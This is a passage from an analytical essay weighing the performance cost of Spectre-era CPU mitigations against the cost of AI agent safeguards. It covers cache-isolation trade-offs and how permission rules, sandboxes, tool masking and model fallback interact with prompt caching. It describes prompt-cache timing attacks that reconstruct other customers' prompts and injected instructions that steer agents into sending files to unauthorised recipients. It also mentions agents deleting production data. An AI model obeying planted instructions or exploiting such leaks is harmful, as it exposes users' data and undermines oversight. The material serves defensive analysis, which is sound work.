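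The best-documented dispute concerned a processor mode called STIBP. Many processor cores run two threads at once with a shared jump predictor, so a hostile program on one thread can influence the predictions made for the other unless STIBP is on. In autumn 2018 the Linux developers turned it on for everyone in version 4.20, which was still in preparation, and copied the change into updates for several versions already in use. People then complained about slow machines.

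Torvalds (2018), the creator of Linux, wrote to the developers' mailing list on 18 November that some workloads had lost 50% of their speed and that nobody had mentioned this when the change was under discussion. Tim Chen, an Intel developer, had measured a smaller loss, 21%, on a benchmark that runs Perl programs. Jiri Kosina, who had submitted the change, got noisy, inconclusive results. In Phoronix's *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20*, one server fell from first place to last on a Solitaire benchmark, though most programs slowed down less.

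Torvalds's main objection was that STIBP slowed down people who hadn't asked for the protection and did nothing for those who worried about such attacks, because they had already turned off the sharing of cores. Torvalds argued that Linux should do as it had with an earlier flaw, where "we default to something that doesn't kill performance". Kosina answered that attacks from one browser tab on another were practical and had been demonstrated, though not for this exact arrangement. Torvalds thought browsers should fix that. Arjan van de Ven of Intel then added that both Intel and AMD advised against leaving STIBP on by default, although only AMD had said so in its documentation.

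*Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) reports that the developers withdrew the change from most of the versions in use and, on 1 December, merged a narrower one into Linux 4.20. It applied STIBP only to programs that requested it or ran in the Linux sandbox seccomp. Phoronix tested the new version and found that the lost speed had returned (*Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance*). Ingo Molnar, another senior developer, announced that anyone who wanted to enable a new protection would have to supply performance measurements with it.

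Linux used to apply the fix for a flaw named Speculative Store Bypass automatically to programs sandboxed with seccomp, including Firefox. From version 5.16, released in January 2022, sandboxed programs had to request the fix, as other programs already did. Behrens notes that Firefox had not done so.

According to Kaplan's *Attack vector controls for speculation mitigations* (2024), Linux by then had more than a dozen options for such protections, and only a security expert could tell when each was safe to disable. Kaplan, an engineer at AMD, proposed letting administrators choose protections by type of attack instead, and the Linux developers accepted the change in July 2025. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* lists five types: attacks by a program on the kernel, by one program on another, by a virtual machine on its host, by one virtual machine on another, and between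 threads on the same core. Protections against all five are on by default, although the default protection for threads does not stop them from sharing a core. According to the documentation, administrators should work out which attacks matter to them and "disable all others in order to recoup system performance".

A company that runs only its own virtual machines, for example, can turn off the protections between guest and host. Later kernels will then apply the fix for a new flaw only if the flaw could be used by a kind of attacker the administrator still guards against. The choices are not fully independent, because the kernel's page tables cover all physical memory, so protecting programs from one another also requires protecting the kernel from programs.

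In summer 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided to remove Spectre protections from Intel's Compute Runtime, the software that lets Linux programs run general calculations on Intel graphics chips, for a stated performance gain of up to 20%. Canonical reasoned, in a statement quoted in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025), that the kernel already dealt with Spectre and that anyone running a modified kernel without those fixes would see a warning, so the extra protection was no longer worth the lost performance. Fudzilla quotes the bug report as saying that Intel's and Canonical's security teams had approved the change and knew of no attacks. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* reports that Intel's own prebuilt packages already left these protections out.

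The change was smaller than Schneier's headline suggests. The processor protections stayed on, and PC Gamer points out that only programs using two computing interfaces, OpenCL and Level Zero, would speed up. Schneier agreed with the decision because these attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have easier options. One reader objected that this assumes researchers have already found all the attacks of this type, even though new ones had been appearing for years.

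### Who kept the protections

Linux developers' view of the threat mattered as much as the slowdown in deciding whether a protection stayed on. Page-table isolation, the fix for Meltdown, was among the fixes that slowed older Intel chips the most, but Linux kept it on by default there. Within a year, the same developers refused to accept a large slowdown from STIBP. In that dispute, Torvalds said a program could use Meltdown "trivially" to steal data, while he called the attack that STIBP guarded against theoretical.

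Cloud companies run code from customers who have no reason to trust one another, so they can't meet O'Callahan's condition for switching protections off. Amazon patched its servers in January 2018 despite the complaints. The slowdown was also small for them, judging by Behrens's results for virtual machines. But even hosts limited the protections they used. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, argued that completely protecting neighbouring virtual machines from one another would require flushing several buffers very often and pausing neighbouring cores, which would slow the machines unacceptably. Linux leaves the full protections against the flaw L1TF off by default because they can reduce performance significantly, according to the kernel documentation.

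Browsers are the stronger case because they kept protections that slowed them down substantially. A browser runs scripts from any site the user visits, and the user has no practical way to vet them. Firefox therefore inserts an extra instruction before each array access in a script, so that the processor can't use an invalid index during speculative execution. This and similar measures against Spectre V1 caused about half of the 15–25% slowdown in Behrens's tests.

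### The threshold for memory protections

Researchers looked for a general rule about acceptable slowdowns years before Spectre. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed defences against memory corruption, a type of bug in C and C++ programs that lets attackers overwrite data and often take control. They concluded that protections slowing programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to gain wide use, and noted that some in the industry put the limit at 5%. The table shows some of their figures.

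| Protection | What it does | Slowdown, average / maximum | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | stops the processor from running data as code | 0% / 0% | yes |
| Stack cookies | detect some overwritten return addresses | 0% / 5% | yes |
| Shadow stack | keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% / 12% | no |
| Full address randomisation, 32-bit | loads the whole program at unpredictable addresses | 10% / 26% | no |
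| WIT | restricts which data each instruction may write | 10% / 25% | no |
| SoftBound | checks the bounds of every memory access | 67% / 150% | no |

Every protection in use had an average slowdown of about zero and every rejected one had a slowdown of 5% or more, so the limit could lie anywhere in between and these figures don't establish a threshold at 10%. The tools' own developers reported the slowdowns, and they used different tests. Szekeres and colleagues also blame compatibility at least as much as speed. They considered WIT's overhead low and thought developers had passed it over because it didn't work with unmodified libraries. False alarms were unacceptable at any speed because each one would crash a working program.

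In *Memory Safe C/C++*, Regehr offers another explanation that doesn't involve a rational limit. People may give slowdowns too much weight because they feel them immediately, while the damage from an attack comes later, if at all. Inertia alone could also be the explanation.

Later adoption fits the view that slowdown was one of the obstacles, but does not prove it. Intel has since built shadow stacks into its processors, and both Windows and Linux can use them. Most large Linux distributions now randomise whole programs by default on 64-bit machines, where doing so slows programs much less than it did on 32-bit ones. Both protections had come to slow programs less, but they had also become stronger, because addresses are much harder to guess on 64-bit machines and Intel's chips protect the shadow stack against ordinary writes. Compatibility had improved too, so these cases cannot show how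 much the smaller slowdown contributed to adoption. Adoption also did not settle the security problem. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, describes a continuing cycle in which developers deploy a defence, attackers find a way around it, and a stronger defence follows.

The Spectre fixes don't fit the 5% or 10% threshold well. Linux shipped protections that slowed operating-system tasks by over 30% on older Intel chips. Firefox's own measures slowed it by only around 10%, but the kernel's protections came on top of that. The threshold may describe how much slowdown people will accept for an additional layer of protection against attacks they already live with. They accepted several times as much to fix a vulnerability that researchers had just shown to exist on nearly every machine.

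### How far the comparison reaches

A processor fix adds a lot of overhead when a program crosses a boundary very often and loses stored work each time. Similarly, an agent safeguard adds a lot of overhead when it runs at every step or forces the server to rebuild the KV cache. In both fields, overhead also depends greatly on design. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) measured the overhead of using a processor's built-in event counters to detect attacks. Reading the counters through the kernel's standard interface added 22%, while reading them directly added 2%.

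Defaults had a large effect. Most people whose machines slowed down in November 2018 had never heard of STIBP, and they lost the protection two weeks later without choosing to. If agents follow this pattern, the safeguards developers turn on by default will matter far more than those they only offer in the settings. Hardware redesign eventually removed most of the slowdown for operating-system tasks, but four years after the disclosure it had not reduced the slowdown in browsers, so a developer who ships an expensive safeguard in the hope of cheaper hardware may wait a long time.

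Page-table isolation permanently closes Meltdown on the chips that need it, whereas a classifier or reviewer model catches only some of an agent's harmful actions. The contrast is smaller for Spectre. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) found that some attacks still worked on patched systems. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, argues that the commonly used fixes, even combined, cover only a small subset of the known variants. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the kernel's measures against processor flaws as best-effort, with no guarantee of safety.

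Randal also reports that older, slower protections remain the most popular even though researchers have proposed ones that are both faster and more complete. The cost argument does not predict this. Hardware makers would have to redesign chips to adopt some of the better ideas, which takes years. An agent developer can replace a safeguard in an afternoon, so this kind of inertia should be weaker for agents.

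A clearer difference between the two fields is that agent safeguards can raise false alarms. Page-table isolation makes a program slower but never mistakes a legitimate program for an attack. People who switched these processor protections off did so for performance, not because the protections had blocked their work. The processor cases are therefore good evidence about speed, but not about how users respond to a safeguard that wrongly interrupts them. An agent user who bypasses permission prompts may be reacting to the interruptions more than to any delay.

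The danger from agents is also harder to dismiss as remote. Torvalds could call an attack theoretical, and Canonical could point to the absence of known attacks, but agents have already deleted production data without any attacker involved. It is also harder to tell when a safeguard on an agent is unnecessary. A Linux administrator usually knows whose programs a machine runs and can drop protections accordingly. An agent reads web pages, emails and other people's code as it works, and any of these may contain an attacker's instructions, so trusting the agent and the person who started it is not enough.

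## Keeping customers' caches apart

A model provider saves the most computing if it stores one copy of a text and reuses it for every customer who sends that text. If two companies use the same coding agent, they send the same standing instructions, and the provider could process them once for both. But a reply that starts from cached text arrives sooner, so anyone who times the reply can learn something about what the cache contains, much as Spectre attackers did with processor caches. A provider that stops sharing cached text between customers closes this leak but saves less computing.

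### How a fast reply reveals another customer's text

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* illustrates the leak with a travel assistant. One user asks for an itinerary for Orlando in August. A second user sends similar requests with various cities and months and measures how soon each answer starts. The answer about Orlando in June starts sooner than the one about Atlanta because its request shares more opening words with the first user's, and the answer about Orlando in August starts soonest. If the application adds a date or a retrieved document to the prompt, the timing can reveal that too. In practice, the matching text would have to be much longer than in this example because providers set minimum lengths for caching.

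Response times are noisy. On their own servers, Pennas and Guarnieri (*CacheSolidarity*, 2026) found that the time gap between cached and uncached replies grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, but almost vanished under heavy load, when requests spent most of their time in a queue. Customers often don't need to time replies, though, because many providers report the number of cached tokens with each one.

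### What the 2024 audit found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. It also timed new random prompts for comparison. After 250 timings of each kind, they compared the two distributions and counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in 100 million. They ran the test first with one user in both roles, then with two users in the same organisation, and finally with two strangers.

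Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation. The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. The audit may have missed some caches, since DeepSeek was caching prompts at the time and the researchers didn't detect it from the timings.

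A match shows only that somebody recently sent the same opening. Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, because one wrong guess ruins everything after it and each guess enters the cache itself. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts in a laboratory, with average success rates of 95% to 99% depending on how much the attacker already knew. The serving program SGLang first answered whichever waiting requests matched the most cached text, so they could use the order of replies, which is a clearer signal than their timing. ByteDance acknowledged the leak, and Wu and colleagues began discussing fixes with SGLang's developers.

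Their test ran on a single graphics chip with simulated users, so it is weak evidence about a large commercial service. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions in *KeyPooling* by testing a commercial service. They recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted from another account, choosing each word from four candidates. Reading a stranger's document would be far harder, and several of their broader attempts failed.

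### Where the boundaries run now

OpenAI keeps caches separate by organisation, according to Sun and colleagues. Anthropic now separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, for customers who call its API directly. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, it separates them by organisation. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called their APIs directly.

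Customers' caches were shared again when Fahey sent the same kind of requests through OpenRouter, a relay that forwards its customers' requests to many providers under its own accounts. Each provider therefore treats all of those customers as one. On Groq, every test request from a second OpenRouter account read text that the first had cached, while on OpenAI 4.8% did. The leak disappeared when each customer connected their own provider account to OpenRouter.

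Sun and colleagues found cross-account reads for 12 of 28 widely used closed models on OpenRouter in summer 2026. Most of the other results were inconclusive. None of the five open-source relay programs they examined separated customers by default. A careful operator can't easily fix this, because Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation and OpenAI doesn't let customers buy additional organisations through self-service. A large relay therefore soon runs out of separate caches to assign.

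### What the remedies protect and cost

The simplest remedy is a separate cache for every user. This protects all cached text, but the server has to process identical prompt openings again for each person. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3–8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3–38.9% on one with 70 billion.

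SafeKV keeps new text private until a background check clears it for sharing. Fixed rules look for obvious identifiers such as phone numbers, a small model checks text the rules don't flag, and the main model decides the doubtful cases, which are fewer than 8% of requests. The check doesn't delay the reply, but if it clears private text by mistake, that text stays exposed until the system detects suspicious reuse. CacheSolidarity monitors how text is reused instead of checking its content. It lets users share the cached opening of a prompt until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, then isolates the text that follows.

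A server can also hide the time difference by delaying fast replies. Gu and colleagues point out that users then lose the speed while the provider still saves computing. Chu and colleagues add that uncached replies vary so much in speed that a convincing delay would have to match the slow ones, removing most of the benefit. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, therefore delay replies only when somebody seems to be guessing. An attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening, so their system counts new continuations of sensitive text and starts the delays after the first. Legitimate users of that text then wait too. In their tests, one attack's success rate on a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 92.4% to almost zero. Even with delays, customers can still tell that text was cached if the bill or usage report shows cached tokens or the discount for them.

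Sun and colleagues propose that customers share a cache only for the opening of a prompt, such as an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions, and only if the operator has checked that it is public. Everything after it would be cached separately for each customer. NVIDIA similarly advises application developers to put a hard-to-guess session identifier right after the system prompt. This deliberately stops sessions from sharing the cache beyond that point, where little text is reusable. However, the identifier may distract the model. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests on local models, adding such a marker cut correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85, but a small trial with a commercial model showed no clear harm.

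| Remedy | What stays exposed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | nothing to other users | first token 50% later on Qwen3-235B and 118% later on DeepSeek-R1 in long chats (Chu and colleagues) |
| Share text that a classifier clears | sensitive text the classifier misses | 12% and 34% later in the same test |
| Share until reuse looks suspicious | the first shared opening | up to 30% lower latency than separate caches (Pennas and Guarnieri) |
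| Delay replies under suspected probing | early guesses and reported token counts | within 1.5% for public text, against 44–46% for separate caches on a 14B model (Yan and Zhang) |
| Share only a verified public opening | use of that opening | 1.7–2.5% higher token cost, against 129–214% for full separation (Sun and colleagues) |

The rows come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Sun and colleagues modelled their costs from assumed prices, and no provider they tested offered customers an enforced way to split the cache like this. OpenAI accepts a cache key with each request, and distinct keys kept customers apart in a small trial. However, OpenAI documents the key as a way to route requests, not as a security boundary.

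### How much reuse crosses between customers

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit, because different users seldom send prompts with long matching openings. If so, providers could restrict sharing at little extra cost. The figures for chat are inconclusive. Chu and colleagues report more reuse between users than within one user's prompts in two of three public data sets. Reuse was 25.5% between users and 7.1% within them in ShareGPT, and 63.1% and zero in a collection of instruction prompts. In the third, a set of multi-turn chats, it was 9.5% between users and 31.5% within them. Pennas and Guarnieri, however, cite SafeKV for 9–60% reuse within users and up to 30% between them. These ranges are nearly the reverse of Chu and colleagues' results, so one of the papers may have switched the two categories by mistake.

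The claim holds up much better for coding agents. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public prompt openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode and found between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that any customer could reproduce. The typical step reads 119,000 tokens from the cache, so at most about 7% of them could match another customer's text, and the rest come from the session's own history.

The effect on the bill is even smaller, because a session needs to store the opening only once and can then read its own copy. At the older price ratios, writing 8,794 tokens instead of reading them costs about 10,100 extra units, which is less than a typical step costs. TraceLab's sessions averaged 84 model calls at roughly 25,500 units each, so one extra write adds about 0.5% to a session's cost. Even if the cache expired before every user request, the extra writes would add about 4.5%.

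This also explains why full separation looks so expensive in Sun and colleagues' model. They attached agent openings to ordinary chats that averaged fewer than two requests each, so the shared opening made up most of the input and each customer had little chance to reuse it. Isolation adds little cost when sessions are long, because each customer can then reuse its own cached opening.

Unlike the Linux developers who withdrew STIBP, the providers in Gu and colleagues' audit had a fix that cost them little on long sessions, and several adopted it within months. This fits the argument that developers ship cheap safeguards, but it doesn't show what the providers would have done if isolation had doubled their costs. They were also under pressure because they knew the findings would become public. The relays fit the argument too, since pooled accounts save them money and trouble and they left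 the leak open. But the shortage of separate workspaces would have held them back anyway.

### When the cache holds the wrong text

Separate caches protect customers only if the serving software keeps track of whose text is where. Programs like vLLM and SGLang divide the cache into small blocks of memory and use tables to record which request may use which block. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past bugs in which these records went wrong. In one, the program released a block that it still listed as the stored opening of a prompt. Another request wrote its own data there, and later requests with the same opening read the wrong text. Such errors don't crash the server, because the software is still reading a valid part of the cache, but the model answers from corrupted context or another request's context.

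KVGuard keeps a second record of which request may read or write each block and whether the block contains valid data, then checks every step against it. It caught all 29 bugs and found eight new ones, with no false alarms. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per output token by an average of 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, and used memory equal to at most 0.11% of the cache. Cheong and colleagues intend it for testing and debugging, not permanent use. Customers' requests therefore run without the overhead, but the checks can catch only bugs that a test triggers.

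A different error can occur within a single customer's session. An agent may read a malicious document, and the application may then reject that step and delete it from the transcript. If the application keeps the session's KV cache to save time, the model still attends to the deleted text. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* on seven open models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, using rejected text that named an unauthorised recipient for a sensitive file. They gave each model the same final instructions with the old cache and with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. With the old cache, the models sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, though two models did so every time and three never did. With the rebuilt cache, no model sent the file to the wrong recipient.

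Ordinary prefix caches, including those in vLLM and SGLang, don't have this problem because they look up only text present in the new request. The problem arises when an application holds on to a session's cache directly, which the standard method in Hugging Face's widely used transformers library allows. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave, but a cache that requires an exact match with the new input should be safe.

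Developers can't reliably fix the problem by telling the model to ignore rejected content. With such a warning, five of the models still made the mistake in 14 of 45 cases, down from 25. Clearing the whole server's cache works, but it forces every other session to rebuild its cache too. For a server with 32 agent sessions, Zhang and Yang estimate 73.6 seconds of recomputation, against 2.3 seconds to rebuild only the affected session. Cutting that session's cache back to the last accepted step also worked in all 36 cases they tried, and it should require even less recomputation because everything before the rejected step remains valid.

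## Which safeguards keep the cache intact and which break it

A safeguard breaks an agent's cache if it changes a token that the server has already cached or the model that reads it. A safeguard that does neither is cache-compatible, and the developer keeps paying the discounted rate for the agent's history.

### Five classes of safeguard

The table sorts safeguards by their effect on the cache. The last class has two rows because its cost depends on how much the other model reads. All costs are for the typical step, with cached reads at 0.1 times the fresh input price, cache writes at 1.25 times and output at 5 times.

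| Class | Example | Agent's cache | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the model | a sandbox, or a permission rule that a program checks | intact | no tokens |
| Fixed text at the start | 1,000 tokens of safety rules in the system prompt | intact | 100 units (0.7%) |
| Text appended at the end | a 200-token warning | intact | 250 units (1.8%), then 20 on each later step |
| Edits to earlier text | redacting a password halfway through the history | lost from the edit onwards | 68,425 units (487%) |
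| Separate call or another model, short input | a check that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50, at the agent's own prices | intact | 1,250 units (9%) |
| Separate call or another model, whole conversation | a different model takes over | useless to the new model | 136,850 units (973%) |

The cost of appended text adds up if a safeguard repeats it. If a program adds a 100-token reminder at each of 100 steps and leaves them all in the context, the reminders cost 62,000 units in total. That is 4.4% of the price of 100 typical steps and less than half the cost of one full cache break. A developer can reduce this to about 12,500 units by deleting each reminder when adding the next. Deleting a reminder edits earlier text, but almost everything after it is new text that the server has to process anyway, so the deletion adds little cost as long as the cached part ends just before the reminder.

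A separate call can read the agent's cache if it uses the same model and begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code summarises long conversations this way, sending the same system prompt, tools and history followed by an instruction to summarise. A safety check built the same way, with a 200-token instruction and a 50-token verdict, would cost about 12,400 units on the typical step. A different model at the same price would cost at least 119,000 units because it would have to read the history for the first time. Reviewer models, which allow or block proposed actions, also need separate calls, but probes don't because they reuse the agent's computation.

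### What a break costs

If the server has to recompute the whole context of the typical step, all 119,875 input tokens go through prefill and into the cache at 1.25 units each. With 1,070 units of output, the step costs 150,914 units, 10.7 times the normal 14,064. An edit halfway through the history leaves 59,500 tokens cached and costs 82,489 units, or 5.9 times the normal price. In general, the extra cost is

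*m* × (*w* − *r*)

where *m* is the number of previously cached tokens after the change, *w* the price of a cache write and *r* the price of a cached read.

The penalty lasts for one step, after which the new text is in the cache. But an average request in TraceLab took only 8.8 model calls. At the price of the typical step, those calls cost about 123,800 units without a break and 260,600 with a single full break, roughly twice as much.

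| Price of a cached read | Edit halfway, against a normal step | Full break, against a normal step | Request of 8.8 calls with one full break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 times | 10.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.05 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra) | 9.8 times | 18.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.025 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 15.2 times | 29.4 times | 4.2 times |

Cheaper cached reads have raised the multiples. In dollars, a full break adds $0.57 on Opus 5.5 and $1.17 on Fable 5.2.

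These multiples apply to sessions with no other cache breaks. TraceLab's average step already includes the cost of expired caches, so one more break adds about 75% to an average request and 8% to an average session of 84 calls. Almost anyone can therefore afford a safeguard that breaks the cache once a day, but one that rewrites early text at every step removes most of the benefit of caching.

### Rules that the model also has to know about

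Permission rules keep the cache intact when a program enforces them. For example, a Claude Code user can forbid commands that begin with "rm", which deletes files. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks such a rule when the model attempts the command, so the model's input doesn't change. Switching from approving edits manually to accepting them automatically doesn't change the system prompt or the tool definitions either.

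Sandboxes are slightly harder to combine with caching because an agent works better if it knows its limits. OpenAI's Codex starts each conversation with a message that describes the sandbox, lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when to ask the user for permission. Editing this message when the user changes the settings would lose most of the cache, so Codex appends a new message in the same format instead (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Both descriptions then remain in the context, and the model has to follow the later one. The sandbox itself works even if the model follows the earlier one.

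Keeping text at the start of the input fixed can delay a new safety rule. Claude Code reads the user's standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md when a session begins. If the user adds "never touch the production database" to that file during the session, the cache stays intact, but Anthropic notes that the new rule takes effect only after a restart, a cleared conversation or a summary. Resumed sessions also keep their original system prompt by default after an upgrade until Claude Code next summarises the conversation, so an old session would run until then without any safety instruction the upgrade added. Users can avoid the delay by typing the rule into the conversation, where it counts as appended text.

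Asking the model to think harder about risky steps can also be expensive. Most Claude models keep a separate cache for each effort level, so raising the level before a dangerous command would cause a full cache break. Lowering it again could cause another if the earlier cache had expired. Claude Code avoids this on Fable 5.1 for users with an API key or a Claude subscription.

### Taking a tool away without deleting it

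Developers can remove a dangerous tool while the agent doesn't need it. For example, an agent that has just read a suspicious email could lose the ability to send messages. But tool definitions usually sit near the start of the input, so removing one breaks almost the entire cache. Lumer and colleagues also warn against changing the set of tools during a session.

Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in an average task, keeps the tool definitions in the input and prevents the model from choosing forbidden tools. A model scores every possible token before it writes one. Manus's program overrides the scores of tokens that would start a forbidden tool's name, so the model can't select them. Ji (2025) explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that related tools share a prefix, such as "browser_" or "shell_", so the program can allow or forbid a whole group at once.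 This practice, called masking, also avoids the errors that removing definitions can cause. When the history mentions tools that the input no longer defines, the model may call tools that don't exist.

Manus developed masking to help the agent choose better actions, but it would also work as a safeguard. It reliably stops the model from calling a tool by name, but the model may get the same result another way. For example, an agent whose browser tool is masked might still download a page from the command line, so the developer would need to mask both tools or restrict network access.

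Masking requires some control over how the model writes its output, and the available substitutes don't always keep the cache. For example, the "tool_choice" setting on Anthropic's API controls whether the model calls a tool and which one, but changing it invalidates the cached messages, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*. Liu and colleagues found that the system prompt made up only 14% of the average Copilot input, so an agent that kept only its system prompt and tools in the cache would lose most of what it had cached.

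Claude Code takes a simpler approach. When a user forbids an entire tool, it normally keeps the tool's definition in the input and refuses any call to the tool. If on-demand tool loading is unavailable, it deletes the definition instead, which breaks the cache. When the definition stays, the model may waste a step on a call that fails. At a read price of 0.1, deleting the definition would be cheaper only if the model wasted about ten typical steps, or about 28 on Fable 5.2.

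### Cleaning text before or after the agent reads it

A filter can remove an attacker's instructions from a web page before the page enters the context. The page hasn't been cached yet, so removing them leaves the cache intact, and the filter adds only its own computation and a delay. If the filter runs in the background and finds the instructions after the page has entered the context, removing them means editing earlier text, which breaks the cache from that point on.

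The cost of a late edit depends on how quickly the filter finishes. If the context grows by 1,700 tokens per step, an edit ten steps later forces the server to recompute about 17,000 tokens, which adds 19,550 units, or 1.4 typical steps. A slow background check is therefore affordable, but it is dangerous because the agent has meanwhile taken ten steps under the attacker's influence, and its later messages may repeat the planted instruction even after the filter has cleaned the page.

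Rewinding to before the page arrived is safer, and it keeps the cache because the remaining history exactly matches what the server stored. But the agent then has to repeat ten steps, which costs about 140,000 units, and rewinding can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Checking text from untrusted sources first is therefore usually better if the filter is fast.

Some edits can be delayed and made in batches, which breaks the cache less often. Claude Code does this when it removes old screenshots to stay under the Claude API's limit on images per request. A safeguard that deletes old personal data could also work in batches, or wait for the next summary, when most of the cache will be lost anyway. Waiting wouldn't be suitable for a password that the agent might leak on its next step.

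Deleting text can also harm the agent's work. Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the context because the model is then less likely to repeat them. Keeping a blocked action in the context and appending the reason for the refusal may therefore be the most useful option for the agent as well as the one that best preserves the cache.

### Summaries that may lose a safety rule

Liu and colleagues found compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, in only 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but these sessions were long and accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the input tokens, reduced the cache hit rate by 66.1%, and took about 22% of the turn's time.

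Compaction breaks the cache but can still save money. In the typical step, removing 72.8% of the cached tokens leaves 32,368. If the summary is 2,000 tokens long, writing it and caching the shorter context adds about 50,500 units. Each later step then saves 8,663 units because the agent re-reads less, so the savings cover this cost after about six steps. At Fable 5.2's lower price for cached reads, that takes about 23 steps, so there is less financial reason to summarise early.

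Compaction is a safety problem because the summary may omit a restriction. If a user wrote "don't change the billing code" two hours ago, the agent will still see that rule only if the summary includes it. Compaction also tends to happen while nobody is watching. Zhu and colleagues found that 86.5% of compactions happened in the middle of the agent's own work rather than after a user's message. Neither study can show how often a summary lost a safety rule.

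Whether a rule survives compaction depends on how the agent rebuilds its context. Claude Code reloads CLAUDE.md from disk after a compaction, so rules in that file return word for word. Bolin describes a newer method for Codex, in which OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item representing the earlier conversation. Users can't read that item to check whether a restriction survived. Manus limits the loss by removing only what it can find again. For example, it drops a web page but keeps the address. A developer could also store the user's restrictions separately and append them after every summary. Appending 500 tokens would cost 625 units, about 4% of the cost of a typical step.

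### Moving a conversation to another model

Switching to a less capable model for requests that look dangerous breaks the cache. Liu and colleagues found that the average hit rate in Copilot fell from 75% before a model switch to 8% on the first call after it, compared with 55% after a new message without a switch. The 8% probably comes from standard openings that the new model had already cached. Copilot's switches happened because users chose another model or because the system responded to rate limits and errors, not for safety.

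Anthropic routes some conversations between models for safety. Its recent models run with classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how developers can have the API retry a declined request on another Claude model. After a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids retrying the original model on every turn, when the same text in the history could trigger the classifier again.

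When a conversation switches models, the customer normally pays to write it into the new model's cache. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged only the price of a cached read if a classifier sent a request to Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). For 119,000 tokens at $5 per million, this lowered the charge from 74 cents to 6 cents. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* confirms that the new model still has to build its cache from scratch, so Anthropic bears the cost of that computation. Haiku 5.5 has no such credit, so customers who retry its refusals on another model pay the full price of the new cache.

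False alarms also affect the bill. When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the refusal concerns biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because Anthropic measures few false alarms in those categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals over cybersecurity or general harms. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers sometimes block harmless technical work.

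Switching models has drawbacks even when it costs the customer almost nothing. The fallback model is often less capable, and it can't always read the original model's stored reasoning. When it can't, the API drops that reasoning. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses another model. Editing the latest message keeps the earlier cache intact if the user responds before it expires.

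This case complicates the argument that developers drop costly safeguards. Anthropic kept one that breaks the cache and covered part of the cost, which suggests it expected customers to object to the charge. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the safeguard. Bricken and colleagues present the fallback as a way to release Fable 5's abilities sooner in all other areas, so without it Anthropic might have had to delay selling the model.

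### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed in 2023 to keep untrusted text away from any model that can act on it. This dual-model pattern works in four steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request. It can use tools but never sees untrusted text.
2. When the task involves an email or a web page, an ordinary program passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
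3. The program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
4. The privileged model writes an instruction such as "show VAR1 to the user", and the program fills in the content.

An instruction planted in the email never reaches the model that controls the tools. But an attacker can still falsify data. If a user asks the agent to send a document to the address in the meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can substitute a different address.

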